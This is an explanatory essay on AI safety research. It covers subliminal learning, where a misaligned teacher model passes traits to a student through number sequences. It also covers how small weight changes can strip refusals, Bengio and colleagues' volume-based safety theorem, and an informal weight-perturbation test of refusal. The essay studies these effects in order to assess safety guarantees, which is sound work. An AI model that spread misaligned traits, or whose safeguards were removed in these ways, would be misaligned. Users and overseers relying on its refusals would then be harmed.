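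The second discovery is *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. When the teacher was misaligned, students trained on its filtered data gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time.

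A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original's by a small amount $\delta_T$. The student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on the number prompts. With $F$ as the Fisher information matrix on those prompts and $\eta$ as the step size, the student's change is $\delta_S=\eta F\delta_T$, so

$$\delta_S\cdot\delta_T=\eta\,\delta_T^\top F\,\delta_T\approx 2\eta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

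where KL is the divergence between the teacher and the original on the number prompts. This can't be negative, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's weights. If the teacher's own change made it like owls more, the student's change will tend to do the same. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a single small step.

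The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, whose weights don't correspond. So a student's distance from the teacher on number prompts wouldn't show whether it had acquired the teacher's trait. Two students could match the teacher equally well on those prompts even if only the one from the teacher's base model had acquired the trait.

### How near and how common

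Safety training is also easy to undo on purpose. Small weight changes in a well-chosen direction can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact, so a short distance from a safe model can't guarantee safety by itself. But training without any push towards danger may still be very unlikely to produce such a change.

For example, suppose a change to a model is dangerous if it points within 60° of either direction along a particular line. Dangerous changes can then be arbitrarily small, so no limit on distance excludes them all. If the model had only two weights, a change in a random direction would be dangerous two-thirds of the time. With 1,000 weights, the probability is below $10^{-60}$. The distance to the closest dangerous model therefore doesn't determine the *volume* of dangerous models, which is the fraction of nearby models that are dangerous.

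*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small volume among all predictors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about a proposed system called Scientist AI. Its predictor estimates the probability that statements are true. The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of starting beliefs. A guardrail uses the predictor's estimates of harm to decide which answers to withhold.

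For a chosen harmful event, a predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The training loss is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior exactly. The team sorts predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and defines two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
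- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction in any band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The bound holds because the fraction of dangerous predictors in each band starts at no more than $R_{\text{shell}}$ and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so the average over the bands is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at first and training makes them up to 1,000 times as common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million.

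### The assumptions behind the theorem

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra if a suitable $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. The hard part is showing that both factors are small.

The paper's argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. In its example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$. The argument doesn't cover harms that take only one wrong answer, such as a dangerous reply to a rare trigger prompt.

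They also offer a geometric version. Suppose the errors of the predictors in a band point in random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions, and harm requires at least a share $v$ of their squared length to fall within $m$ particular dimensions. On average the share is $m/d$. If $v$ is larger than this, the fraction of predictors that reach it is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac d2\left(\frac md\ln\frac{m/d}{v}+\Big(1-\frac md\Big)\ln\frac{1-m/d}{1-v}\right)\right]$$

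The expression in round brackets is the KL divergence between two coins, with heads probabilities of $m/d$ and $v$. With $m=1$, $d=1{,}000$ and $v=\tfrac14$, which is the 60° example again, the bound is about $10^{-61}$. (The published formula has the two coins the wrong way round. It would give $10^{-253}$, far below the true value of about $10^{-64}$.)

Real errors are unlikely to be independent or to point in random directions. A predictor that systematically underestimates the risk of one kind of conversation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so if 1% of predictors had that flaw, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the argument can fail if harmful errors line up with directions in which the loss barely changes. This is a serious concern because, in emergent misalignment, a change to one weight matrix altered a model's answers to many unrelated questions.

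The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on *consequence-invariant* training, which may penalise a predictor for an inaccurate forecast but must never favour it because of what its forecasts cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' reactions and choosing between trained versions by their results after deployment. The team argues that without any signal pointing towards harm, training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident.

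Training a model without rewarding it for consequences may not be enough to prevent misalignment. The training that produced emergent misalignment had no such reward and only imitated fixed examples, yet it made misaligned answers far more common. Bengio and colleagues could reply that their predictor wouldn't imitate the examples, because their design records each text as something a particular author wrote, and the predictor explains that author's behaviour instead of copying it. This is a reasonable answer, but their paper only sets requirements for converting text into that form and doesn't supply a finished method.

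The wider safety argument has other conditions:

- The starting beliefs and the dataset must be neutral, and nobody may have chosen them to steer the system towards harm.
- The exact posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail. The team notes that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so checking each one isn't enough.
- Training must never reach a kind of predictor that random initial weights had no chance of producing.

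$R_{\text{shell}}$ is also very hard to measure. Networks with random weights almost always have a high loss, so sampling them gives practically no information about the low-loss bands that contain useful predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

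### A small test of volume

In 2026, one researcher informally tested an open 8-billion-parameter chat model by making random changes to it through an add-on with 6.8 million adjustable parameters. Of 180 changed versions, 117 had a loss on ordinary text within 0.05 nats of the original's.

The safety score was the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant reply, averaged over 12 harmful requests. The original model scored 2.05, and a score below zero would have counted as unsafe. The lowest of the 117 scores was 0.98, and that version still refused all 12 requests when it generated full answers.

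This is only weak evidence that dangerous models are a small fraction of those nearby. The researcher largely expected the result, because earlier work had found that refusal depends mainly on a single direction in a model's activations. In a space with 6.8 million dimensions, a random change typically has only about 0.0004 of its length along any given direction. Also, with 117 samples, the true fraction of unsafe models could still be as high as 3%, far larger than the fractions in the theorem.

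The test also checked whether the loss penalises moves towards less safe versions of the model. Moving towards the version with the lowest safety score raised the loss about 27% less than an average random move of the same length. But 2 of 30 random moves raised it no more than that, and the other versions showed no clear link between lower safety scores and smaller rises in loss.

The experiment measured neither factor in the theorem. It sampled networks around one trained model rather than random networks, and it used refusal of 12 requests as a crude proxy for avoiding long-term harm.

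### Average, worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A small average KL divergence can support a guarantee about average performance if a developer measures it on a fair sample of users' prompts. Such a guarantee helps with forgetting, where the concern is a general decline, but not with rare disasters.

A worst-case guarantee needs a limit that holds for every prompt, such as the cap on probability ratios in best-of-$n$ sampling and quantilizers. Testing a sample of prompts can't establish such a limit, and a proven bound based on weight distance would probably be too loose to be useful for large networks.

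A guarantee based on volume is only probabilistic, and the probability applies to each training run rather than each answer. If the theorem's bound were one in a million, a developer would have at most that chance of producing a dangerous predictor. But if the developer did produce one, every user would receive the same dangerous predictor, and it could cause harm consistently. The bound also does not protect against someone who deliberately modifies the finished predictor, since that person can choose the direction of the change.
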